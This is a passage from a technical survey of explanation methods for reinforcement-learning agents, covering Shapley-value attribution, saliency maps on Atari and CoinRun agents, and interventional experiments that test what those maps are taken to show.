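The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in $C$ come before $i$. Shapley proved that this is the only way to divide credit that meets four conditions. The credits add up to the difference between knowing all the features and knowing none. Two features that always make the same difference get equal credit, and a feature that never makes a difference gets none. If two games are combined in some proportion, the credits combine in the same proportion.

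### What is the credit for?

The formula works for any output, so someone still has to decide which output to divide up. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) show in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* that dividing up an action value brings back the problem of the white queen. Their simplest example is a small grid in which the best action is always north. Going north is worth 8 from the two squares in the lower row and 9 from the two in the upper row, so the average is 8.5. In the lower row, the vertical coordinate gets a Shapley value of −0.5 because knowing it lowers the estimate from 8.5 to 8, even though the agent goes north whatever the coordinate is.

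*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025), an extended version of the work, separates three things a feature can contribute to. The first is behaviour, the probability of an action. The second is prediction, the estimate of future reward. The third is outcome, the reward the agent can expect if it has to act on partial information in this one state and normally everywhere else.

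They illustrate the difference with a self-driving car that follows road signs. The sign at the first junction points right and gives a distance of 10 miles, and the sign at the second points left and gives 2 miles. Both turns at the first junction lead to the goal by equally long routes, but a wrong turn at the second takes the car off the map. The car loses 1 point for each action and gains 10 for reaching the goal.

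| Junction and action | Credit for | Direction | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, turn right | Behaviour | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| First, turn right | Outcome | 0 | 0 |
| First, turn right | Prediction | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Second, turn left | Behaviour | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Second, turn left | Outcome | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| Second, turn left | Prediction | +0.25 | +0.25 |

At the first junction, the sign makes the car turn right, doesn't affect how well the car does, and indicates that the goal is still far away. A single heat map labelled "importance" could show any of these.

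The value of a situation also doesn't always show why the agent chose an action. In noughts and crosses, an agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so the expected reward is zero in every position. When the opponent has two in a row and the agent has to block, the prediction credits are zero for all nine squares, but the outcome credits are highest for the opponent's two squares. Several earlier studies applied SHAP, a software package that approximates Shapley values, to an agent's value function. Beechey and colleagues cite these studies and warn against reading such results as explanations of what the agent does.

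### What does it mean not to know a feature?

The four conditions don't determine what the agent would do with some features missing. Beechey and colleagues average its action probabilities over the states it actually visits that share the known features:

$$v(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(a \mid S) \,\big|\, S_C = s_C\big]$$

The car sees a distance of 10 miles only with an arrow pointing right, so the distance alone is enough to tell which way the car will turn. Direction and distance therefore share the credit equally, but they would do so even if the car's network ignored the distance and just followed the arrow.

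The alternative is to fill in the missing features at random, independently of the known ones. A car that follows only the arrow would then turn right half the time when the arrow is unknown, whatever the distance, so direction gets 0.5 and distance gets 0. This matches what the network computes, but it requires feeding the network signs that never occur, such as an arrow pointing right with a distance of 2 miles. Beechey and colleagues prefer the first approach because a network's response to an impossible state is hard to interpret, and because trained networks tend to use all their inputs to some degree. But the first approach gives half the credit to an input that the network ignores, which is a serious drawback for someone concerned with fidelity. Both approaches meet Shapley's conditions, so those conditions can't be used to choose between them.

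The guarantee also doesn't prevent people from misreading the numbers. Beechey and colleagues stress that Shapley values don't reveal causes or the agent's internal reasoning. In 2023 they explained in detail why a simulated taxi's vertical coordinate mattered more than its horizontal one, but in 2025 they reported that they had accidentally swapped the two coordinates.

### The cost of all combinations

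With $n$ features there are $2^n$ combinations, and each requires an average over the agent's states. Beechey and colleagues say that exact calculation is close to its limit in a version of Minesweeper with 16 squares, which has 65,536 combinations and about 175,000 states. A deep Q-network for Atari takes 28,224 pixel values as input.

*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) avoids the full calculation by training two extra networks. The first receives a state with some features blanked out and is trained to predict the agent's action probability. Many states look alike once features are missing, so its best prediction is the average probability over those states, which is the $v(C)$ in the formula. The second network outputs one credit per feature and is trained to make the credits of any group of features add up to the change that the first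 network predicts for that group. After training, one pass through the second network explains a state.

In a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, small enough to calculate the true values, the mean squared error fell below 0.01, or a typical error below 0.1. Beechey and Şimşek also trained the networks on versions with up to 36 features and at least 280 billion states. Training converged reliably, but nobody can check those credits against the true values, so a low training error shows only that the second network matches the first. They have not yet tested the explanations on users.

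### Credit for single chess pieces

*Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (Spinnato, 2025) applies Shapley values to the pieces on a chessboard. The method converts Stockfish's evaluation into a probability that White wins. Its baseline is a board with only the two kings, a draw that counts as 0.5. The Shapley values of the other pieces add up to the difference between this baseline and the evaluation of the full position. In one example, a free white rook contributes 0.56 to White's chances, while a black rook hemmed in by pawns contributes only 0.32 to Black's. In another, a white pawn counts in Black's favour because it blocks a checkmate that White could give on several of the boards with some pieces removed.

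These credits explain the evaluation of the position, not the choice of move, as Spinnato notes when he contrasts his method with SARFA. In the Bb6 position, a large credit for White's queen would be correct. Dividing up the probability of the move instead would cause a different problem, because the bishop is missing from half of the reduced boards and Bb6 isn't a possible move on them.

Many of the reduced boards break the rules of chess, for example because the side to move is already giving checkmate. Spinnato then lets the other side move, and if the position is still illegal, he scores it as a draw (0.5). Switching sides can distort the credits because a single turn can decide a tactical position, and the default score can distort them because it ignores any advantage in pieces. The kings have to stay on the board, so they never receive credit. In one of his examples from a tournament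 game, the best move is a king move, but the method can't show that the king matters.

Trying every combination of pieces is practical for up to about 14 pieces besides the kings, which takes about five minutes per position on a laptop. A full board has 30 such pieces and over a billion combinations, so the method has to sample them. Spinnato also warns that a piece's credit is an average over many boards, most of which look nothing like the game being played, and not the change in evaluation from removing that piece from the actual position.

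## What have saliency maps revealed about trained agents?

Most conclusions drawn from saliency maps began with someone watching an agent play with a heat map overlaid on the screen. Greydanus and colleagues used their blur method to study three agents that play well above human baselines, one each for Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout. They made saliency videos of three episodes, each 2,000 frames long, and noted what stood out.

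### Strategies read from the maps

The Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent couldn't return. From its saliency maps, Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had overfitted to this one opponent, learning a precise series of moves that works because the ball and the opponent are fully predictable. As the ball approached, blurring the agent's own paddle changed the policy, while blurring almost anything else, including the ball, changed it very little. After the winning shot, the map centred on the ball. From watching the agent play, the researchers had thought that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top.

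The maps alone don't establish that the agent is as brittle as suspected. The agent may already have stored the ball's path in its memory, which blurring the image doesn't change. A dark ball on the map would then mean only that the latest view of the ball added little. A researcher could test for brittleness by having the agent play an opponent that moves differently.

The Space Invaders agent seemed to aim, but you couldn't tell from its play whether it was targeting single aliens or firing into dense groups. In the videos, the actor's map highlighted one alien, the agent then fired at it, and the critic's map highlighted the same alien shortly before the reward arrived. You would expect this order from an agent that selects a target. Maps of half-trained agents instead highlighted the shield in front of the ship, which fits their habit of firing upwards without aim.

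Strong Breakout agents often dig a tunnel through one side of the wall, so that the ball bounces around above the bricks and scores quickly. Greydanus and colleagues found that the critic's saliency map showed little activity until the far left of the wall lit up within a single frame and stayed lit for the next 70 frames. They had expected possible tunnel sites to be salient from early in the game. They describe the sudden change as the agent entering a "tunneling mode", an interpretation that other researchers later tested by experiment.

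In Pong and Breakout, shrinking the agents' memory by 1% changed the policy most just before the ball reached the paddle, but there was no clear pattern in Space Invaders. The timing could be because the agents rely on remembering the ball's velocity, though any disturbance at that moment might have had the same effect.

### Why some agents play badly

The same training procedure never produced an agent that beat human baselines in three other games (Ms. Pac-Man, Frostbite and Enduro), and the saliency maps showed possible reasons.

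| Game | What the player should watch | What the map highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | The ghosts | Corridors that the agent had already cleared of dots |
| Frostbite | The platform to jump to next | The goal at the top of the screen |
| Enduro | The car ahead | Distant mountains |

In Ms. Pac-Man, saliency maps suggested that several partly trained agents inferred Pac-Man's position from the cleared corridors and tracked neither the ghosts nor Pac-Man itself. This led Greydanus and colleagues to examine the reward, and they found that the agent received zero reward when a ghost caught it. The agent could therefore learn that being caught was bad only from the points it then failed to collect. The maps didn't prove that the reward caused this behavior.

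Nobody knew beforehand what the agents relied on, so all these interpretations of the maps could only be judged by how well they fitted the agents' play. This is a weak test because a person who sees a map and a behaviour side by side can usually think of a story that connects them.

### An experiment with a known answer

Greydanus and colleagues built agents that they could expect to rely on particular parts of the screen. They added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of each frame in Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout, with one pixel for each possible action. The bright pixel marked the action an expert agent was most likely to take. They then trained new agents to predict the expert's choices. These agents could succeed by reading the hint and ignoring the game, so the researchers call them overfit. Control agents were trained the same way but with random hint pixels, so they had to learn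 from the game itself.

Training stopped after 3 million frames, when all the agents were scoring at or above human baselines. The researchers couldn't tell the overfit agents from the control agents by watching them play. The saliency maps clearly distinguished them in all three games, highlighting the hint pixels only for the overfit agents. After seeing the overfit agent's maps, most of the 31 students surveyed also named the hint pixels as its main source of information.

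The hint-pixel test is stronger evidence than the other cases because the researchers knew the right answer before they drew the maps. If the hint pixels had stayed dark for the overfit agents, the method would clearly have failed, whereas researchers could have drawn some account of the Pong agent's strategy from almost any map. The control agents were needed to check that the method wasn't simply responding to contrast. Small bright squares change a lot when blurred, so a method that did so would have highlighted them for both kinds of agent.

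The experiment shows only that blurring can locate a strong cue in a fixed place, not that a person can read a plan, such as aiming or tunnelling, from a sequence of maps. The agents also learned by imitating an expert rather than from reward, and their shortcut was very simple.

### Editing a network to check a reading

Another way to check an interpretation is to change the network and predict what will go wrong. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) did this in *Understanding RL Vision*, using the platform game CoinRun. The agent runs and jumps past buzzsaws, enemies and lava to reach a coin at the end of the level. A program generates each level at random, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a route. The network receives one 64 by 64 colour image at a time and has no memory, but two small squares in the corner of the image indicate the agent's speed. The agent is rewarded only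 for reaching the coin, so the state value estimates the chance of completing the level, slightly discounted for time.

Instead of tracing the value back to the pixels, Hilton and colleagues traced it to the third of the network's five convolutional layers. They used integrated gradients. If $A(x)$ stands for the layer's activations on image $x$, and $F$ for the part of the network that turns those activations into the value, the attribution is

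$$A(x) \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F\big(\alpha A(x)\big)\, d\alpha$$

The method raises all the activations together from zero to their actual levels, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies each average by the activation. Unlike an ordinary gradient, this gives credit to a unit whose effect has levelled off. Suppose a unit raises the value by twice its activation until the activation reaches 0.5, and has no effect beyond that. If its activation is 1, the average gradient is 1, so the attribution is 1, the full amount the unit added. The layer's attributions sum to the value of the image minus the value when every activation in the layer is zero. Hilton and colleagues call positive attributions "good news" and negative ones "bad news".

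The researchers condensed the layer's 32 channels into a few features using non-negative matrix factorisation, which finds groups of channels that tend to contribute together. To learn what each feature detects, they collected the patches of real frames that activate it most. Some features responded to coins, some to buzzsaws, and some to enemies moving left. They had first tried to generate pictures of what a chosen part of the network detects by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels to activate that part. This works for image classifiers, but here it produced only clouds of colour. The researchers suspect that the network recognises objects by small configurations of pixels, a shortcut that works on real frames but behaves unpredictably on other images.

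These labelled features made it possible to trace individual mistakes. In one failed level, an enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. The network has no memory, so it couldn't account for the buzzsaw while it was hidden, and the agent drifted too far right to avoid it. In another level, the network's estimated chance of success jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the coin feature responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background. Elsewhere, the estimate fell from 94% to 85% because the buzzsaw feature responded to the agent crouching.

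The researchers then edited the weights of the next layer so that it could no longer receive a chosen feature. If the feature's direction in activation space is $v$, the edit applies the projection

$$P = I - \frac{v v^{T}}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

which removes the part of the activations that lies along $v$ and leaves the rest alone. If the buzzsaw feature really is how the agent sees buzzsaws, the edited agent should run into them and otherwise play as before. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 levels that each agent failed, by cause.

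| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving-enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made collisions with buzzsaws about 34 times as frequent and left other failures about as frequent as before. Removing the other feature mostly caused collisions with left-moving enemies. Collisions with right-moving enemies also rose, perhaps because enemies can turn around. This is good evidence that the features do what their labels suggest, since removing a mislabeled feature would have caused a different kind of failure from the one its label implies.

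When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible to the original agent (last row), it failed 32.20% of levels because of them, far more than the edited agent did. By that measure, the edit had only about 39% of the effect of complete blindness to buzzsaws. Repeating the edit raised this to at most about 50% without damaging the agent's other abilities. The network therefore has other ways of detecting buzzsaws, which the interface never displayed.

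The results also depended on how varied the training levels were. Hilton and colleagues trained networks on seven different numbers of levels, from 100 to 100,000, with two networks for each number. Two researchers then judged how many of each network's features were interpretable. The average rose from 20% at 100 levels to 84% at 100,000, while success on unseen levels rose from about 63% to 99%. The ratings were subjective and not fully blind. Hilton and colleagues suggest that varied training produces interpretable features, but they call this explanation "highly unproven". If it is right, networks trained on a typical Atari game, which has fixed screens, are less likely to have interpretable features.

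A saliency map that highlights the coin can also be misread. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of a level, and a network can divide credit for the expected reward between them in many ways, even giving the wall negative credit and the coin too much. The agent also may not be pursuing the coin. Koch, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a slightly different version of CoinRun and found that they had learned to move right instead of seeking the coin. "Move right" is a rule about actions, with no location on the screen, so no region of a heat map could represent it.

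### Reliance on objects over the course of training

Beylier and colleagues computed their profiles, which give each object's share of the relevance, from the same 50 frames throughout training. They drew the frames from a pool that came half from untrained agents and half from trained ones, and every frame had to show all the objects without overlaps. Because the frames stayed the same, any change in a profile must have come from changes in the network's weights.

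They applied this to four learning algorithms on Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man, with ten agents for each combination of algorithm and game. The algorithms were A2C and PPO, which are actor-critic methods; DQN, the deep Q-network; and QR-DQN, a variant of DQN that estimates the distribution of possible future rewards instead of the average. All agents had the same network design up to the output layer.

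In Breakout, relevance shifted early in training from the bricks and the score display to the ball and the paddle under all four algorithms, before the scores improved. The bricks' share of relevance later rose to about 60% in DQN and QR-DQN agents but stayed near 20% in A2C and PPO agents. This split doesn't match the difference in scores, because QR-DQN, A2C and PPO all reached about 400 points, while DQN reached about 200.

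The researchers tested what the difference meant by changing the colour of the bricks. DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their score at some stages of training, while A2C and PPO agents were almost unaffected. Recolouring the score display and the wall above it, which changed a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of the agents. The experiment confirmed a weakness that was visible in the profile but not in the score.

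The replay buffer seems to be part of the cause. It stores past experience for reuse during training, and only DQN and QR-DQN have one. When Beylier and colleagues varied its size from 100 to a million entries, larger buffers raised the bricks' share from about 25% to 60%. DQN agents with small buffers coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, so the buffer can't be the whole explanation.

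Profiles differed between algorithms in all four games. On a scale from 0 (indistinguishable) to 1 (completely separate), the values ranged from 0.80 in Pong to 0.93 in Ms. Pac-Man.

The researchers also built a version of Pong to isolate the effect of reward. In one variant a second ball brought no reward, and in another the agent scored each time it hit that ball. Agents in the second variant relied mainly on the extra ball, and in 100 controlled trials where they could reach only one ball, they usually chose it. Agents in the first variant relied mainly on the ordinary ball, but the extra ball kept some relevance and they sometimes went after it. Swapping the two balls' colours made no difference.

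The third case involves agents trained with PPO to control a simulated human arm with 26 muscles, using camera images and information about the arm's position. One task was to press whichever of four buttons matched the colour on a display. The profiles gave the arm's position more weight than vision, and the researchers suspected that the agents had memorised where the buttons were. They then trained ten new agents with buttons that moved by up to 10 cm, and these agents relied significantly more on seeing the buttons.

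This evidence is weaker than that from the recoloured bricks. The new agents scored −4.5 on average, compared with 76.4 for the originals, so they had not learned to make good use of what they saw. Moving the buttons for the original agents would have tested the suspicion directly. Gradient maps showed the same difference between the two groups, but the statistical test was inconclusive.

The Atari patterns were broadly the same with the other saliency methods that Beylier and colleagues tried, though the exact shares varied. The shares also depend on how objects look. In the researchers' own version of Pong, doubling the size of the ball increased its share even before training began. "60% of the relevance is on the bricks" therefore means little alone, and comparing two agents on the same frames is much safer. Relevance propagation also put more of its total on objects than the other methods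 did, which placed over 60% on the background in the researchers' Pong. They count this as an advantage, but it shows that the maps are easier to read, not that they reflect the network's decisions more faithfully.

### Comparison with human gaze

While Beylier and colleagues compared agents with one another, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared agents' attention with people's in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*. The human data came from eye-tracking expert players, who played Atari games almost frame by frame and so had time to look where they needed to. Agents get into situations that experts avoid, so the researchers trained a network to predict where a person would look in any frame. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with real gaze on held-out data, where 1 would be a perfect match.

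PPO agents trained from different random starting points had almost identical blur maps across six games, with a correlation of 0.92. Training raised the maps' correlation with predicted human gaze from 0.17 to 0.32, but they were still far more similar to one another than to the predicted gaze.

As training went on, similarity to human gaze rose with the game score, with an average correlation of 0.81. This figure alone is weak evidence of a link, because any two quantities that rise during training will correlate. The evidence is stronger when compared with other maps. Similarity to a map of on-screen motion had a correlation of only 0.40 with the score, and similarity to a map of eye-catching colours and edges fell as scores rose. Across finished agents trained with other algorithms, the correlation between gaze similarity and score was 0.63. This pattern is not a rule, however, since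 Beylier and colleagues found that QR-DQN and PPO scored about the same on Breakout with very different profiles.

Guo and colleagues used human gaze to sort agents' mistakes into two kinds. For each game, they compared the agent's saliency maps with human gaze in 100 frames from just before the agent lost a life. If the maps matched human gaze less closely than in ordinary frames, they inferred that the agent had overlooked something. If the maps matched more closely, they inferred that the agent had registered the right objects but chosen a bad action. By this test, agents failed at perception in Montezuma's Revenge and at choosing actions in Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest. In one Ms. Pac-Man frame, the map highlights both Pac-Man and the ghost it is about to run into.

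Greydanus and colleagues had concluded the opposite, that their agents for the same game didn't track ghosts at all. Both conclusions can be right, because the agents were different and were trained differently. But the result of the gaze test could also have another explanation. Just before a collision, the ghost is close to Pac-Man and little else matters, so a person's gaze and an agent's map may highlight the same spot even if the agent rarely takes account of ghosts in time.

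The discount factor clearly affected what the maps highlighted. At 0.9, where rewards more than a few dozen steps away hardly count, the Breakout agent's map centred on the ball. At 0.9999 it centred on the number of lives left, and at the usual 0.99 it showed both. Maps were most like human gaze at 0.9, and agents trained at that setting also scored 15% higher in Seaquest and 18% higher in Ms. Pac-Man than those trained at 0.99. Human gaze is an imperfect standard, because people can keep the number of lives in mind without looking at it. Guo and colleagues therefore also used a measure that penalises an agent for missing what people look at, but not for relying on other things as well.

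### Maps as a training signal

Guo and colleagues suggested that human gaze could guide agents towards the right objects early in training. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* instead uses the agent's own saliency maps, in simulated walking robots and a robot arm controlled from images. The image-processing layers learn to predict what follows from an action, and to infer the action from what followed, first from the full image and then from a copy that keeps only the most salient pixels. In the two-legged walker, the average score was 341 with no weight on the masked copy, 439 with a weight of 0.5, and 396 with a weight of 1, so too much emphasis on the salient pixels reduced the gain. Removing the whole prediction task gave 345, which suggests that the benefit came from the masked images rather than from prediction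 itself. In a simulated cheetah, the task barely changed the score, which was 600 without it and 602 with it. The gains in the walker show that masks can help a network learn, but not that they accurately explain how the finished policy chooses its actions.

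## Do the explanations people read from saliency maps survive experiments?

Most strategies that researchers have read from saliency maps, such as the Breakout agent's "tunneling mode", rest on someone's interpretation of a video. Atrey and colleagues counted how often researchers test such interpretations. Among 90 papers, they found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, with 46 claims in total. In every claim, researchers interpreted the bright regions as what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 (87%) they also explained its behaviour. They provided further experimental evidence for only three of the 46 claims (7%).

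A few papers supplied a large share of the 46 claims. Yang and colleagues' 2018 study of agents for Enduro, Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite supplied 17, none of them tested. Two of the 11 papers ran an experiment on their claims. All eight claims from Greydanus and colleagues count as untested, because their hint-pixel experiment checked the method, not what they wrote about aiming or tunnelling.

Experiments supported all three claims that were tested. Annasamy and Sycara suspected in 2019 that their Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they added a pellet beside a route it had followed in training. The agent ignored the pellet and kept to its old moves. Their Space Invaders agent tended to shoot from the far left, and it kept doing so, without success, after they inverted the triangular formation of enemy ships. Rupprecht and colleagues based the third claim, about oxygen in the submarine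 game Seaquest, on synthetic screens they had generated, so it hardly counts as a reading of a saliency map. The people who made each claim also chose its test, and these three results are little evidence about the other 43 claims.

Some of those 43 claims would be hard to test. One claim about Seaquest is that the agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy and shot at it. An agent that shoots at anything in front of it would do the same, and it is unclear what experiment could distinguish the two.

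### From a reading to a prediction

Atrey and colleagues propose that researchers write their claims in a fixed form:

$$\{\text{concepts } X\}\ \text{are salient} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the agent has learned } \{\text{representation } R\},\ \text{resulting in } \{\text{behaviour } B\}$$

In the case of tunnelling, people see that the bricks are salient and infer that the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, which leads it to move the paddle to send the ball there. If the agent does recognise tunnels, a tunnel should be salient wherever it is, because the network's weights don't change after training.

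Testing this requires moving the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues did so using ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets a researcher set the position of every object. They changed the game's state and had the game draw the new frame, which avoids the impossible screens that saliency methods often create by altering pixels. Altering pixels also may not change the things the claims are about, such as tunnels and enemies.

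Atrey and colleagues distinguish distortions, which change only pixels, from semantics-preserving interventions, which change the game's state but keep the concept in question. For example, a wall of bricks with a tunnel in it still has a tunnel after it is mirrored. They warn against "fat-hand" interventions, a term from causality research for changes that accidentally alter something else that matters. Their example is teleporting the player to a new position.

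They tested three claims on agents trained with A2C. The agents had no memory of earlier frames beyond those in their input. They made gradient, blur and object saliency maps for these agents, and measured an object's saliency as the average saliency within a box around it.

### The tunnel in Breakout

Atrey and colleagues started with a Breakout frame whose saliency map was bright around a tunnel. They shifted the bricks sideways by different amounts, which should have left the tunnel's saliency nearly unchanged, but it faded when the bricks moved left and grew when they moved right. The paddle was on the right, so perhaps only tunnels near the paddle mattered. To test this, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the tunnel's saliency still depended on its location. When they mirrored the wall, with or without the ball and paddle, the bright patch didn't move to the tunnel's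 new position either.

They conclude that the idea that agents learn to aim at tunnels "does not hold for all possible tunnels". An agent could still learn to aim only at the tunnel it usually digs. If it always digs on the same side, it gets no practice in aiming at the other side during training, and nothing in an ordinary network forces it to treat left and right alike.

Atrey and colleagues also didn't test the last part of the claim. They measured how saliency changed when the tunnel moved, but not where the agent then sent the ball. Their agent had no memory, unlike the one Greydanus and colleagues had watched.

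### The score in Amidar

Amidar is a game like Pac-Man, in which the player has to cover every passage on a board while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure, although it contains no information about where to go. The agent may have used the score as a clock. Amidar is deterministic, so an agent that repeats its route will see the same scores at the same places and could learn which move goes with which score.

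Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways and followed the first 1,000 steps of play, averaging over 50 samples. For each step, they calculated how the reward and the score's saliency differed from normal play, then correlated the two differences.

| Displayed score | Object map | Blur map | Gradient map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | not given |
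| Random number from 1 to 200, changed every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed at a number from 0 to 200 | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Starts at 3,000 and falls by 1 to 20 each step | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

All four changes made the agent play worse, to different degrees, mostly because it died earlier. But the score's saliency followed almost the same course as in normal play. Even at the strongest correlation, 0.286, differences in saliency account for only about 8% of the variation in reward differences.

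Atrey and colleagues write that the object-map correlations were insignificant for all but one of the changes, but by their own figures three of the four were significant. This gives the maps little support, because with around 1,000 time steps even a very weak correlation passes a significance test, and the test wrongly assumes that successive steps of a game are independent. Some of the correlation may also come from how the researchers handled early deaths. After an agent died, they set the saliency to zero and kept the reward at its last value, which can push both below normal at the same time.

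Changing the score changed how well the agent played, so the network does use that part of the screen, as the maps indicated. The damage to play is also what we would expect if the score served as a clock. But the maps looked much the same whether the agent was playing well or about to die, so nobody could tell from them which was happening. Atrey and colleagues call the agent's behaviour "underdetermined" by saliency, meaning that the same saliency is compatible with different behaviour.

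### The enemies in Amidar

In the Amidar videos, enemies seemed more salient when they were close to the player. This naturally suggests that the agent has learned to identify nearby enemies and so avoids them. Atrey and colleagues measured the distance and saliency of all five enemies over 1,000 frames of ordinary play. Then they moved salient enemies closer to or farther from the player and measured their saliency again. If nearby enemies are more salient, the correlation between distance and saliency should be negative.

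| Enemy | Object map, ordinary play | Object map, enemy moved | Blur map, ordinary play | Blur map, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.13 |
| 2 | −0.30 | 0.04 | −0.19 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.12 | −0.02 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| 4 | −0.28 | −0.03 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.05 | −0.06 | −0.22 | 0.03 |

Atrey and colleagues report no correlation for object maps, even in ordinary play, and conclude that the viewers had seen a pattern that wasn't there. This is roughly right, except for enemy 4. The −0.30 for enemy 2 is probably a misprint for −0.03, which would fit the reported p-value of 0.35.

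In the blur maps from ordinary play, viewers would have seen a real but weak pattern: all five enemies were more salient when they were closer, and all five correlations were statistically significant. When the researchers moved the enemies, the pattern disappeared for four of the five. Something else that tends to occur when enemies are near, such as the player being in a certain part of the board, may have raised their saliency. Only an intervention could have revealed this. The evidence is weaker than it appears in the table, though, because enemy 1, the only one whose correlation remained significant, also had the largest sample.

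For gradient maps, all the results with moved enemies are zero, including the p-values. The saliency probably didn't vary in those frames, in which case the test could not have found an effect.

### A false map or a false reading?

A saliency map is a measurement, and the explanation someone reads from it is a theory about that measurement. Either can be wrong when the other is right. For example, a blur map can be accurate in all the Breakout frames even if the agent has no concept of a tunnel.

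The Breakout argument only works if the saliency maps accurately reflect what the network computes. Atrey and colleagues infer that the agent doesn't recognise tunnels in general because the saliency doesn't follow the tunnel. If the maps were inaccurate, we could learn nothing about the agent from the missing saliency, and the tunnel explanation would be untested rather than refuted. Checking the maps requires a test of fidelity, such as those Huber and colleagues ran on agents for four Atari games.

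The score experiment is more damaging because the researchers measured behaviour independently of the maps, through the reward. The maps may still be accurate, since saliency measures how strongly the outputs depend on the score, not what the outputs are, and so has no reason to change when the digits do. But that means people can't infer behaviour from the maps, and most of the 46 claims were attempts to do so.

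Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are an exploratory tool, useful for suggesting hypotheses but not for explaining an agent's decisions. Their three case studies are a narrow basis for such a general conclusion, since they cover two games and one training algorithm, and the researchers chose the claims by looking for behaviour that was atypical, interesting or popular. Average saliency in a box doesn't measure the shape of the bright region, and it includes whatever else is in the box. The altered game states may also be unfamiliar to the agent, which may never have seen a mirrored wall in training. The fact that a saliency map contains no information about why a region matters supports the conclusion better than these experiments do.

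### Later experiments on game state

Nobody seems to have published a direct repeat of the three case studies, but other researchers have since found a misleading map in Pong. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2024) drew saliency maps for agents trained with PPO and DQN. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggests sound play. The researchers then made the opponent's paddle invisible while the opponent went on playing. The ball and the agent's own paddle were still visible, which is all a person needs to return the ball, but the agents' scores fell to the level of random play.

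The opponent's paddle is programmed to follow the ball up and down with a small delay, and the correlation between their vertical positions is above 99%. An agent can therefore infer where the ball is from the opponent's paddle. Delfosse and colleagues take the result as a reason to doubt the fidelity of the maps. A misreading of the maps would explain it at least as well, because they did highlight the opponent's paddle but couldn't show that the agents were using it in place of the ball.

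A missing paddle could also disrupt an agent simply because it is unfamiliar. In another version of the game, the opponent stays visible but stands still after returning the ball. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports that altering the opponent's behaviour also lowers performance. This is close to the test needed to check Greydanus and colleagues' suspicion about their own Pong agent, although the agents here were different.

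Blüml and colleagues extended this kind of test to many more games with HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 altered versions of Atari games. The games' source code is not public, so HackAtari overwrites values in the console's memory while the game runs. Most of the changes are meant to make a game easier, such as stopping the cars in Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road. If an agent does worse at an easier game, greater difficulty can't be the reason.

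For every algorithm tested, agents lost performance across a set of variations on 17 games. IMPALA agents coped best among those that learn from pixels, but still lost more than half their performance on 10 of 15 games. Human players who had practised on the originals did better on 13 of the same 15 variations. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where the variation was a new maze.

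Blüml and colleagues argue that saliency maps help to locate the decisive parts of the input but don't explain the reasoning, and that only altering the environment can expose a shortcut explicitly. The second claim is too strong, because Delfosse and colleagues first noticed the Pong shortcut in an agent they had built to be readable. This agent turns the screen into a list of objects and their relations, and a decision tree picks the action. The tree relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles. The experiments then confirmed the problem, and after the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects, agents of this type could play both the normal game and the one with the invisible opponent.

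A drop in score also doesn't identify the shortcut that caused it. An agent that has only seen moving cars could fail among parked ones for several reasons. To find the actual reason, a researcher still needs a specific claim, the kind Atrey and colleagues' template produces, and a change to the game that tests it.

### Readings that passed

Recent work on saliency has taken the verdict more as a reason to run experiments than as a reason to give up the maps. Beylier and colleagues write that 7% of claims had been verified. That is slightly too generous, because the figure counts claims that came with any further experimental evidence. They accept that a saliency profile alone can't establish that an agent uses a feature, and they make behavioural tests a standard part of their method.

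Two of their readings passed such tests, one about the bricks in Breakout and one about the two balls in Pong. Both concern only which object an agent relies on. The readings that failed also covered what the agent was doing with the object, such as aiming at a tunnel or keeping track of an opponent. The cases are few, but we would expect this difference because saliency maps show what an agent depends on but not why.

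### Changing actions, memory and whole episodes

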